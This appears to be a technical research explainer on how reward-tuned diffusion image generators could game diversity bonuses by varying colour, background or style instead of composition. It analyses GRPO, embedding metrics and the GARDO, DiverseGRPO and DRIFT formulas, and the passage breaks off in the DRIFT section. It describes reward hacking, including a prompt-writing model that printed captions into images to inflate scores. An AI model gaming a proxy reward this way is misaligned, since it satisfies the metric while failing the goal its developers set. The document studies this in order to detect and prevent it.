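# Superficial variation as a way of gaming diversity bonuses in reward-tuned image generators

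## What is a diversity bonus, and when is it being gamed?

A diversity bonus is extra training reward that an image generator receives when its pictures for one prompt differ from each other. Developers add it because a generator tuned to score well with a reward model, a program that rates pictures roughly as people would, tends to produce nearly the same picture each time someone repeats a prompt. A computer measures how much the pictures differ, and that measurement can rise because they show different poses and layouts, or because the same picture appears in red, blue and green. A generator that collects the bonus by recolouring is gaming it if the people who set the bonus wanted more than new colours.

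### How a picture comes out of noise

The generators in question are diffusion models or their near relatives, flow models. Training starts by ruining real pictures with random noise. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, give the recipe in one line:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

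Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. As $t$ grows, the picture's weight $\alpha_t$ shrinks and the noise's weight $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost only noise remains. The network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the program generates new random noise and the network cleans it up in small steps, using the prompt at each step. A flow model does the same job by learning a velocity, the direction in which the numbers in the noisy picture should move at each moment. Because the starting noise is random, repeating a prompt should give a new picture every time.

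Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the early denoising steps determine the broad kind of picture and the later ones fill in fine detail. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, measured this by generating several pictures that shared their early steps and then diverged. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in how different the finished pictures looked.

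### How reward tuning narrows the output

Reward tuning adjusts an image generator so that its pictures score higher with a reward model. Some reward models are networks trained on people's choices between pictures (PickScore is a common one). Others apply a rule, such as checking whether software can read the requested words on a shop sign.

A widespread tuning method is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt; He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, used groups of 24. The reward model gives each picture a score $r_i$, and the method compares that score with the group's own average:

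$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the picture's advantage. Suppose four pictures score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes the denoising steps behind the last picture more likely and those behind the first less likely. The advantage depends only on how a picture's score compares with the others in its group. As He and colleagues note, when all the scores in a group are nearly equal, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that may mean nothing. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator, with a weight $\beta$ that they choose.

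The reward model scores each picture alone. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a high-scoring picture is the only one of its kind or one of twenty copies. Liu and colleagues, in *DiverseGRPO*, worked out where that leads. Sort the possible pictures for a prompt into kinds, let $w_k$ be the share of kind $k$ in the output, and let $\bar r_k$ be its average score. The share then changes at the rate

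$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \bar r\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over all kinds. A kind with a slight edge keeps growing until it is the only one left. This is diversity collapse, the loss of variety among pictures made from one prompt after reward tuning. It does not take a bad reward model to cause it. Jena and colleagues proved that with no restraint at all, the generator with the highest expected reward returns a single picture per prompt. The penalty for straying softens this, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, show that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the optimum slides to the same place.

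Jena and colleagues made six pictures for the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic" with Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator, and six more from the same starting noise after tuning it on PickScore. The tuned pictures scored high but had lost nearly all their variation in pose and background. Their tuning method passes the reward's gradient straight back through the generator, but GRPO, a different method, has the same effect. The tuned models in *DiverseGRPO* gave nearly identical faces from much the same camera angle, and in *GARDO*, plain GRPO training on a test of object counts and positions lowered the diversity score from 21.84 to 15.6.

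A diversity bonus changes the basis on which pictures in a group are compared. Some methods add a term for difference from the rest of the group to each picture's quality score, while He and colleagues multiply the advantage of good pictures by a distance. Both approaches require someone to choose how to measure the distance between pictures.

### Measuring how far apart pictures are

Researchers compare pictures using embeddings rather than pixel by pixel, because a small shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a vision model such as DINOv2 computes from a picture, and pictures with similar content and appearance tend to get similar lists. Another common choice is DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike.

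An embedding works like an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the usual measure of difference is the angle between two arrows. The cosine distance between embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}$$

which is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they stand at right angles. For a whole group, the simplest summary is the mean pairwise distance, the average of $d_{ij}$ over all pairs. The *GARDO* figures above are of this type (presumably multiplied by 100).

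*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) points out that one very odd picture can raise a set's average diversity score. If three pictures are identical and a fourth shares nothing with them, the mean pairwise distance is 0.5, because three of the six pairs are a distance of 1 apart. That is half the score of four completely different pictures.

The Vendi Score handles this better. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" describes how varied a population is. Put the similarity of every pair of pictures into an $n \times n$ table $K$, with 1 on the diagonal. Divide by $n$ and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which add up to 1. Then

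$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If no two have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. Between these extremes, the score estimates how many distinct pictures the set contains. The set of three copies and one different picture scores about 1.75, a quarter of the way from the minimum of 1 to the maximum of 4. A single outlier raises set-level scores like this one much less, but it does raise them, so Harrington and colleagues' claim that it cannot is a little too strong.

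The differences that raise a Vendi Score depend on the similarity measure used. Friedman and Dieng illustrate their formula with coloured shapes, where two items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one of the two, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, four triangles in four different colours have a similarity of 0.5 for every pair and score about 2.93. Four different shapes in a single colour get the same score, so varying only the colour earns as much as varying only the shape. This equal weighting is visible in the rule, but when similarity is computed from an embedding, the weighting is hidden in a trained network and nobody chose it explicitly.

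A top score therefore needs careful interpretation. Harrington and colleagues adjusted only the starting noise of SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator, and raised the Vendi Score for groups of four from 2.0 to 4.0, which nominally means that the four pictures have nothing in common. The mean DreamSim distance, which they had not optimised, rose from 0.262 to 0.457 on a scale with a maximum near 1. The pictures had become more varied, in pose as well as colour, but not nearly as much as a perfect score suggests.

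### Surface variation and structural variation

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), which proposes a tuning method meant to preserve a range of good answers, lists composition, viewpoint, lighting, object arrangement and artistic style as things that can change while a picture stays faithful to its prompt. Structural variation is change in the subject, its pose, the viewpoint, the layout or the number of objects. Surface variation is change in colour, background, texture or style while the composition and the way the subject is drawn stay the same. Chen and colleagues built a test of collapse around identity, style, layout and tone, which divide fairly cleanly into structural (identity and layout) and surface (style and tone).

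A generator gaming the bonus through surface variation would keep the astronaut, the unicorn, the pose and the framing fixed while changing other features of the image. A colour shift gives the same scene in orange, then teal, then violet. A background swap puts the same rider in front of a nebula, a desert and a city skyline. Texture noise adds grain, brushwork or fine patterning that alters the picture's feel up close without changing what it shows. Stylistic jitter makes some images a bit more like photographs and others a bit more like comics. Any of these could spread the embeddings apart, but how far depends on the embedding and has to be measured.

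The boundary between superficial and meaningful variation is not sharp. Backgrounds are hard to classify because a new background can be a new layout. Jena and colleagues also counted background variation among the things their tuned generator had lost, so restoring it is at least part of the repair.

Surface variation is not always gaming. *GARDO* formally defines a stand-in reward as hackable if a generator that maximises it can end up worse on the true goal than the generator it started from. For a diversity bonus, the stand-in is the embedding distance and the true goal is whatever variety the developers or users wanted. If a designer asks for one logo in eight colour schemes, the true goal is variety in colour. Other people want new backgrounds or new art styles. Even *DiverseGRPO*, whose bonus aims at new "visual modes", lists lighting and style alongside composition as examples of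 modes, so a bonus for new lighting is legitimate by that paper's standard.

Taken strictly, the definition also requires comparing the tuned generator with the original. A tuned generator that recolours a single composition is probably worse than the untuned model, which still varied its compositions, but it may be no worse than the same model tuned without a bonus. A looser test is more useful in practice, which is to count the bonus as gamed when it rises without restoring the variety it was meant to restore.

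### Broken and off-prompt pictures

An image generator can also collect a diversity bonus in cruder ways, since a nearly black picture or a picture of the wrong thing is very different from a good one. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write sets of four prompts for a fixed image generator. When diversity was the only reward, the diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but an automatic measure of prompt match fell from 0.865 to 0.228. A penalty for poor prompt match brought that measure back to 0.857 and left diversity at 0.458. The language model then learned to raise the prompt-match score by having the original prompt printed inside the picture as a caption. Discouraging this took a further penalty, from a model of human preferences.

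This resembles ordinary reward hacking in image tuning, where generators reach high scores with unrealistic, artifact-filled pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents this pattern across many reward settings. Developers guard against it by checking quality and prompt match. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the Vendi Score with a quality measure, and in *GARDO* the distance multiplies only advantages that are already positive, so a bad picture gets no bonus for being unusual.

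None of these checks is likely to stop surface variation, because a teal astronaut on a teal unicorn matches the prompt as well as an orange one does and may look just as good. This is an inference from what the checks measure, and nobody has demonstrated it in a training run, but it is the reason to treat surface variation as a separate problem. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) gives an example of how little quality checks have to do with composition. One method for steering a generator towards high reward returned four pictures that all cleared the quality bar but had nearly the same composition. Other methods gave more varied sets in which some pictures fell below the bar, including a car that was almost entirely black.

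A diversity reward can also fail because its scope is too narrow. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used GRPO to stop a generator from giving everyone in a crowd the same face. When the reward covered only faces within one picture, the generator repeated faces across pictures instead. It satisfied the reward without producing the variety the designers wanted, though not by making superficial changes.

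### How much direct evidence there is

Very little. No published training run appears to have set out to catch an image generator collecting a diversity bonus through surface variation. The nearest observation comes from Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, who compared ways of getting more varied pictures out of an existing generator, FLUX.1-dev, with no further training. One rival method, CNO, adjusts the random starting noise. They judged its output to have "superficial stylistic diversity rather than meaningful structural variety". The scores for groups of eight pictures hardly reflect that verdict:

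| Method | DINOv2 distance | DreamSim distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.57 | 0.27 | 2.77 |
| CNO | 0.63 | 0.39 | 3.46 |
| Method of Bhat and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | 3.57 |

CNO, the supposedly superficial method, earns almost the full score on DreamSim and the Vendi Score. DINOv2 separates it more clearly from the competing method, with gains over ordinary sampling of 0.06 for CNO and 0.11 for the other. But the researchers who called CNO superficial judged it by eye and were promoting the competing method. If they are right, surface variation can earn nearly the full score on the first two measures. Their experiment involved no reward tuning, so it doesn't show whether a generator would learn to do this in training.

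In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) asked six off-the-shelf generators to each draw three pictures for each of 150 abstract Chinese words, such as "loyalty", which made 900 groups of three. For each group they measured the distance between the image embeddings and the distance between short descriptions of the pictures' central visual idea. In 15.8% of groups, the images were further apart than the median but the ideas were closer together than the median, a pattern they call pseudo-diversity. For one generator, NextStep-1.1, the share was 31.3%.

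The overall figure of 15.8% mostly reflects how loosely image distance tracks the idea behind a picture. Because the cut-offs are medians, about 25% of groups would count as pseudo-diverse if the two measures were unrelated, and none would if they matched perfectly. Wang and colleagues also count a new composition as a surface change if the metaphor stays the same, so some of their pseudo-diverse groups may contain the structural variation that a diversity bonus is meant to restore.

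## Why would a generator vary colours and backgrounds rather than compositions?

A generator gets the diversity bonus by varying its pictures, but this usually lowers its main reward, because it has to produce pictures other than the one the reward model scores highest. Colour changes could therefore give a higher total reward than new compositions if they reduce the main reward less, even if each one adds less to the bonus.

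### A small cost model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $v$ be the amount of one kind of variation in a group, from 0 (all the pictures alike in that respect) to 1 (as varied as the generator can make them). This variation earns a bonus of $\lambda w v$, where $\lambda$ is the weight developers give the bonus and $w$ is how strongly the embedding responds to variation of that kind. It loses $cv$ in main reward. The net gain is

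$$(\lambda w - c)\,v$$

so the variation pays once $\lambda$ exceeds $c/w$. Take $w = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ for structural variation, and $w = 0.3$ and $c = 0.05$ for surface variation. With $\lambda$ at 0.3 and each kind at its maximum, the sums are:

| Kind of variation | Bonus | Cost | Net gain | Pays once λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Surface | 0.09 | 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.17 |

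For any $\lambda$ between 0.17 and 0.5, the highest-scoring generator varies the surface as much as it can and keeps a single composition. Below that range, neither kind of variation raises the score, and above it both do. Surface variation earns less than a third of the bonus of structural variation, but its penalty is only a tenth as large.

The result depends on the numbers. If surface variation lowered the base reward by more than 0.15, or if the embedding's response to it fell below 0.1, structural variation would become worthwhile at a lower $\lambda$ than surface variation. Raising $\lambda$ above 0.5 would also bring new compositions back, though the generator would still recolour them. With a real bonus, raising $\lambda$ may be less effective, because embedding distance has a ceiling and a group already spread out by colour may gain little from new poses.

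Assuming that the lost reward grows linearly with variation also makes the choice between surface and structure look too clear-cut. Near the peak of a smooth reward, small departures barely reduce the reward, so $cv^2$ may be a better estimate of the loss than $cv$. The best amount of variation is then $\lambda w / 2c$, which at $\lambda = 0.3$ gives 0.3 for structure and 0.9 for surface. The generator would change composition a little and colour a lot, which would be harder to spot than a row of astronauts that differ only in colour.

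### Why a new composition costs reward

The replicator equation that Liu and colleagues derived in *DiverseGRPO*, in which higher-scoring kinds of picture crowd out the rest, gives one reason to expect a cost. For any two kinds, it follows that

$$\frac{\text{share}_1(t)}{\text{share}_2(t)} = \frac{\text{share}_1(0)}{\text{share}_2(0)}\; e^{(\bar r_1 - \bar r_2)\,t}$$

Suppose the best composition outscores a rival by 0.5, the best colour scheme outscores a rival by 0.05, and each pair starts out equally common. By $t = 6$, the best composition is about 20 times as common as its rival, while the best colour scheme is only 1.35 times as common. To stop the rivals from becoming rarer, a bonus would have to add 0.5 to the rival composition's score but only 0.05 to the rival colour scheme's.

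In the equation, however, every kind of variety lowers reward in proportion to its reward gap. If the gap were larger for colour than for composition, colour variety would disappear first. The explanation therefore works only if composition affects reward models' scores more than finish does.

That premise looks right for some rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes training Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures piece by piece instead of denoising them. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a model that scored prompt match, the generator drifted towards simple scenes with the object in the centre. A detector can find a large central object easily, and the colour of the wall behind it probably matters little unless the prompt specifies it. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a strong bias in its reward model, which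 gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. The generator sometimes added people who were not in the prompt.

There is also evidence that a generator can vary its compositions without losing much reward. Jena and colleagues combined a tuned generator with the original one, letting the original dominate the early denoising steps and the tuned one the later steps. The mixture recovered much of the original's variety and gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than the usual penalties for straying from the original. If many compositions can reach a high score once a tuned generator has finished them, then 0.5 overstates the reward lost through structural variation, at least for the preference models they used.

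### When layout and finish settle

The success of that mixture fits the finding in *DiverseGRPO* that the first third of denoising accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. On average, each step in that third mattered nearly four times as much as a later step. Liu and colleagues measured diversity with DreamSim, which gives a single score for overall difference, so the 66% combines layout, colour and everything else, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

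*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) identified patterns of activity inside Stable Diffusion 1.4 that corresponded to recognisable objects and styles, then strengthened or weakened them at different stages of denoising. Early changes could put a dog, a bee or a book in a chosen quarter of the picture. Changes in the middle stage could no longer move objects, but they could give the whole scene a cartoon look. Changes in the final stage affected only minor texture. Newer generators also settle their layout early. *CAST* (2026) measured how well each step's forecast of the finished picture matched the prompt. The match stopped improving rapidly after about 11% of denoising in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, and by then the forecasts already showed the main layout.

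A generator could therefore keep its early steps nearly the same for every picture in a group and vary its later steps, producing pictures with the same composition but different surface details. This is an inference from the timing, and it explains variation in texture and style better than variation in colours and backgrounds.

*Critical windows* (2024) added noise back to 250 pictures of cars made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, denoised them again, and checked which features survived. The car's size and background settled before the intensity of its colour, so the background settled with the layout. The gap was small, since all three settled within roughly the first tenth of the process. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) found a wider gap. Changing the prompt from a standing cat to a sitting one after the first of four stages did not change the cat's posture, while colour and style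 took shape over the first two stages.

Colour may begin to form before the first denoising step, in the starting noise. In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) split the starting noise for SDXL into coarse, medium and fine patterns, then recombined those from ten noise samples in all 1,000 possible ways. The images clustered mainly by their coarse pattern, which governed both the overall structure and the colour scheme. In an untuned generator, a new colour scheme therefore tends to come with a new layout. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features inside a diffusion model, reports that broad areas of colour form before fine geometry, the reverse of the order found in the car experiment. The results may disagree partly because "structure" can mean either an object's rough position or its exact outline, which settle at different times.

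The timing evidence only partly supports the cost model. It shows that a generator can change some of the finish without disturbing the layout, as the model assumes, but not how much reward such a change loses. A late shift towards grey could be easy to make and still score badly.

Timing could also matter after collapse has set in, because training can reinforce only the pictures that turn up in a group. If the early steps lead to the same layout almost every time, new layouts rarely turn up, while small differences in finish appear in every group because GRPO training adds fresh noise during denoising. Surface variation would then have an advantage even if it lowered the reward as much as structural variation did. This advantage need not be decisive. Liu and colleagues show a rare side view of an elephant appearing at training step 720, and their bonus kept such views in the output.

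The penalty for straying from the original generator also matters here. It applies only to the first four denoising steps, where it protects variety in layout. The later steps carry no penalty, so the diversity bonus could make the images' finish more varied or the main reward could make it more uniform, depending on which has the stronger effect.

### Reward models have tastes in colour and light

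The main objection to this explanation is that changing colours and backgrounds may also lose reward. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used preferences from several reward models to tune two inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture, and had GPT-4 rate the results. BrushNet's pictures were brighter, busier and more vivid after training on HPSv2, a common preference model, than after training on PickScore. The ratings differed by 10.6 points for colour and 8.0 for composition. For the other inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, the differences were only about one point, so the strength of the effect depends on the generator as well as the reward.

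Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of these tastes in the human choices behind the two reward models. They took 1,000 pairs of pictures from each training set and compared the winners with the losers:

| Winner's lead over loser | HPSv2's data | PickScore's data |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| Composition | 3.65 | 0.25 |
| Colour | 4.07 | −0.19 |

In HPSv2's data, colour separated winners from losers slightly more than composition did. These gaps don't measure how much reward a generator loses by varying either one, and the composition rating seems to track a scene's intricacy more than its layout. Still, the gaps give no reason to think that HPSv2 is ten times as sensitive to composition as to colour. If both kinds of variation lowered the reward by 0.5 in the model above, surface variation would bring a net gain only once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.67, well above the value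 at which structural variation would.

Other training runs also suggest that colour and style are not free to vary. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that Janus-Pro developed vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours when trained with HPS as a reward. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the generator drifted towards an anime look when the prompt did not call for realism. Tuned generators also lose variety in tone, which would be odd if tone were free to vary.

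But a reward that favours vivid colour does not penalise every change of colour. Orange, teal and violet can all be vivid, so a generator might change the hue and lose little reward if it keeps the saturation high. A reward that favours anime may score a pink sky and a green one equally. Some surface changes probably lower the reward more than others, and using a single $c$ for all of them hides the difference. The same goes for composition, where a reward that requires a centred subject might allow many poses.

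Some developers deliberately make reward models less sensitive to surface changes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around 5 million votes. Its developers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures and added noise to the pixels, so that the model would depend less on such details. This is sensible protection against a generator that raises its score by increasing saturation. But it should also mean that varying these details changes the score less, so a generator could earn a diversity bonus by varying them with little effect on the rest of its reward. This is an inference from the purpose of the training and would need testing.

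Under GRPO, the penalty for varying colour or composition also depends on the other pictures in the group. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that common reward models give very similar scores to pictures made from one prompt, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation tends to magnify trivial differences. If every picture in a group has the same composition and only the colours differ, the colours account for the whole spread in reward, and the division makes even a small spread count as much as a large one. If developers add the bonus to the reward before the division, as in *DiverseGRPO*, both are scaled by the same factor, so the bonus needed to offset a loss of reward doesn't change. If they normalise the two separately, a reward difference of 0.05 between colours can weigh as much as a difference of 0.5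 between compositions.

### Measuring the real costs

To replace the invented numbers, a researcher would start from the picture a tuned generator produces most often for a prompt and change one thing at a time. The drop in the reward model's score gives $c$ for that change, and the distance between the embeddings of the original and changed pictures gives $w$. Surface variation becomes worthwhile at a lower bonus weight than compositional variation wherever its ratio $c/w$ is lower.

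Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, took 100 face pictures, edited 40 attributes one at a time at four random strengths, and scored all 16,000 results with seven reward models. For HPSv2.1, stronger edits towards an oval face went with higher scores (a correlation of 0.49), as did stronger edits towards rosy cheeks (0.41). The score therefore followed a change of shape and a change of colour about equally consistently. These correlations measure how reliably the score follows each edit, but not how many points the edit gains or loses. Replacing a generic caption with one written for each picture generally weakened the link between attractiveness and score, so score changes measured without realistic prompts could mislead.

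*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) describes a method that could be used to test changes in composition. It flips a picture, tilts it by up to 10 degrees, or moves the main object to a corner at the same size, then compares the score with that of the original. It also checks that the cutting and pasting has not left visible seams that could affect the score. Recoloured pictures would need the same check. Neither recolouring nor these composition edits can produce a new pose or camera angle, which would require generating a new picture.

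Extending the branching experiment in *DiverseGRPO* could show how much reward a generator's own pictures lose with each kind of variation, without any editing. In that experiment, pictures share the first third of their steps and then diverge, which shows what the generator can vary after most of the layout has settled. Liu and colleagues recorded only how different these pictures were. The extension would also score them with the reward model and compare them with pictures that diverged from the start.

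## How do the bonuses in use score surface changes?

The bonus for recolouring a picture depends partly on the embedding and partly on the formula that turns distances between embeddings into reward. Three published tuning methods, GARDO, DiverseGRPO and DRIFT, use quite different formulas, so a set of pictures that gets a high bonus under one can get none under another. Each method also has safeguards, mostly against broken or ugly pictures.

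### Four recolourings against two compositions

This example uses two sets of four pictures with invented cosine similarities. Set A is one composition in four colour schemes, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8. Set B has two compositions, each drawn twice, with a similarity of 1.0 between duplicates and 0.5 between pictures with different compositions.

In Set A, all six pairs of pictures are 0.2 apart. In Set B, four pairs are 0.5 apart and two are 0 apart, so the mean distance is larger, but every picture has a duplicate. The Vendi Score eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 in Set A and 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0 in Set B.

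| Measure | Set A: one composition, four colour schemes | Set B: two compositions, each drawn twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.20 | 0 |
| Vendi Score | 1.80 | 1.75 |

Two of the three measures give the recolourings the higher score, but small changes in similarity would reverse the Vendi Score result. If the recolourings had a similarity of 0.82 instead of 0.80, Set A's score would drop to 1.72, below Set B's. Set B would also score higher than Set A if its duplicates had a similarity of 0.95 instead of being identical, which would raise its score to 1.97. This second case is more realistic because the fresh noise in GRPO training makes exact duplicates unlikely. The nearest-neighbour result is more robust, since Set A scores higher whenever its recolourings are further apart than Set B's near-copies.

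GARDO's bonus uses each picture's distance to its nearest neighbour, and DRIFT's uses each picture's average distance from the others. DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures into clusters and gives a larger bonus to those in small clusters. None of the three methods uses the Vendi Score as a reward.

### GARDO: distance to the nearest neighbour

He and colleagues compute embeddings with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and find $d_i$, the smallest cosine distance $d_{ij}$ between a picture and any other in its group. They then multiply the picture's advantage by that distance, but only if the advantage is positive:

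$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}, \qquad A_i^{\text{shaped}} = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An advantage of +1 shrinks to 0.2 for a picture in Set A. For a picture in Set B it shrinks to 0, so training reinforces neither composition. Negative advantages are unchanged. The printed formula shrinks every positive advantage, since the distance is below 1 for any two embeddings less than a right angle apart. It shrinks the advantages of unusual pictures least, although He and colleagues describe the method as amplifying the rewards of such pictures.

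Because the factor is based on the distance to a picture's nearest neighbour, adding a second composition may not raise it. Suppose a group contains two compositions, each in two colour schemes. Every picture's nearest neighbour is the same composition in the other colours, 0.2 away, so every picture gets the same factor as in Set A. GARDO's groups hold 24 pictures, so a generator with six compositions would draw each about four times, and the factor would mostly reflect how much those repeats differ from each other. Much of that difference is likely to be surface variation.

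A composition that appears only once, at a distance of 0.5 from everything else, keeps two and a half times as much of its advantage as a recolouring does. The formula therefore favours a new composition only until a second copy appears.

He and colleagues say that multiplying avoids having to balance a separate bonus against the main reward, and that restricting this to positive advantages keeps bad pictures from gaining by being unusual.

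The restriction still lets attractive recolourings earn the bonus, and it can exclude new compositions. Suppose three recolourings score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 with the reward model, and a new composition scores 0.80. The advantages are +0.82, +0.57, +0.32 and −1.70. All three recolourings qualify for the diversity factor. The new composition doesn't, and training makes it less likely, just as it would without any bonus. If changing the composition lowers the reward more than changing the colours, as in the cost model above, new compositions will more often score below the average and fail to qualify. A new composition that scored above the average would qualify and get the larger factor.

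GARDO has another safeguard, a selective penalty for straying from a reference generator. For each picture, the program calculates

$$\mathcal{U}(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \text{mean}_n\, w(\hat R_n(x))$$

where $w$ is the share of other pictures in the batch that this one outscores, $\tilde R$ is the main reward, and the $\hat R_n$ are two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. The penalty applies to roughly the tenth of pictures with the highest $\mathcal{U}$. A picture that beats 95% of its batch on the main reward but only 30% on the other two scores 0.65 and is a likely target. A handsome teal astronaut that beats 80% on the main reward and 75% on the others scores 0.05 and probably escapes. The penalty also compares the generator with a recent version of itself, since the program resets the reference at least every 100 training steps, so it does little to hold on to the original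 generator's range of compositions.

The starting noise used in training may matter as much as the bonus formula. He and colleagues start every picture in a group from the same random noise, so the pictures can differ only through the noise added during denoising. Cohen and colleagues found that in SDXL the starting noise largely determines both layout and colour scheme. If the same holds for GARDO's generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a training group will show less variety than a user gets from fresh noise each time, and the distances between its pictures will mostly reflect what the later noise can still change. It is unclear how much of that is composition, because noise added early in denoising can still alter the layout.

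He and colleagues also report diversity with DINOv3, so any surface change that DINOv3 registers can raise both the bonus and the published score.

### DiverseGRPO: a larger bonus for smaller clusters

Liu and colleagues, in *DiverseGRPO*, start from the DreamSim distance $d_{ij}$ between every pair of pictures in a group. They turn each distance into an affinity, which is near 1 for similar pictures and near 0 for dissimilar ones:

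$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly affinity falls with distance. The program then carries out spectral clustering. It divides each affinity by the square root of the product of the two pictures' total affinities, computes the eigenvectors of the resulting table, and uses them to sort the pictures into $k$ clusters. (The paper refers to the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. For the table as printed, the useful ones have the largest.) A picture in a cluster of $n_k$ pictures, out of $N$ in the group, gets the bonus $E_i$ and the total reward $R_i$:

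$$E_i = \sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}, \qquad R_i = Q_i + \beta E_i$$

Here $Q_i$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta = 0.7$ is the weight of the bonus, not of a penalty. If a group of 24 pictures splits into clusters of 20 and 4, each picture in the large cluster gets a bonus of $\sqrt{24/20} = 1.10$ and each in the small one gets $\sqrt{24/4} = 2.45$. After weighting, the bonus is 0.95 higher for pictures in the small cluster.

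That lead depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Four side views among twenty front views get it, and so do four teal pictures among twenty orange ones, if the clustering separates them.

Whether the program splits the pictures by colour depends on $k$ and $\sigma$. Suppose all 24 pictures share a composition, with a distance of 0.01 between pictures of the same colour and 0.05 between orange and teal. With $\sigma = 0.02$, affinity is 0.88 within a colour and 0.04 across colours, so the split is obvious. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the figures are 0.999 and 0.97, and the pictures look like a single cluster. But if $k$ is fixed at 2, the program will still split them by colour. The leading eigenvector has the same sign for every picture, but the second is positive for one colour and negative for the other, for any gap between the two affinities, however small.

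A fixed $k$ therefore makes the method divide near-copies by whatever difference remains. Choosing $k$ separately for each group could prevent this. With a wide $\sigma$, a rule that based $k$ on a large drop in the eigenvalues would put all 24 pictures in one cluster and give each the same bonus. Liu and colleagues give no values for $k$ and $\sigma$, or a rule for choosing them, in their method description or list of training settings, so the main text doesn't show which behaviour to expect.

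The safeguard in DiverseGRPO is the quality score $Q_i$, which lowers the reward for an ugly picture. Its strength depends on the scale. The PickScore values in the paper's results are around 0.88. If training uses the same scale, a lead of 0.95 is larger than a typical picture's whole quality score, and $Q_i$ would only weakly discourage even poor pictures. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report quality on a par with ordinary GRPO. On any scale, a teal picture that matches an orange one in quality loses no reward for its colour.

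The best evidence for the method in *DiverseGRPO* is an elephant example on the project page, where a heatmap of the distances clearly separates the rare side views from the majority. When a group contains a difference that large, the clustering will probably find it before it finds a difference in colour. The method is more worrying when a group has no such difference left.

### DRIFT: average distance, rescaled within the group

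DRIFT comes from Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a different team from the one behind DiverseGRPO. They measure a picture's diversity as its average squared distance from the others in its group:

$$d(x^i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \left\|\mathcal{E}(x^i) - \mathcal{E}(x^j)\right\|^2$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the DreamSim embedding, which builds on three other vision models. Liu and colleagues preferred it to the compressed code that diffusion models use internally, because that code may miss meaningful differences between pictures.

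If the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance. Every picture in Set A then has $d = 0.40$ and every picture in Set B has $d = 0.67$, so the measure ranks the two compositions above the four recolourings.

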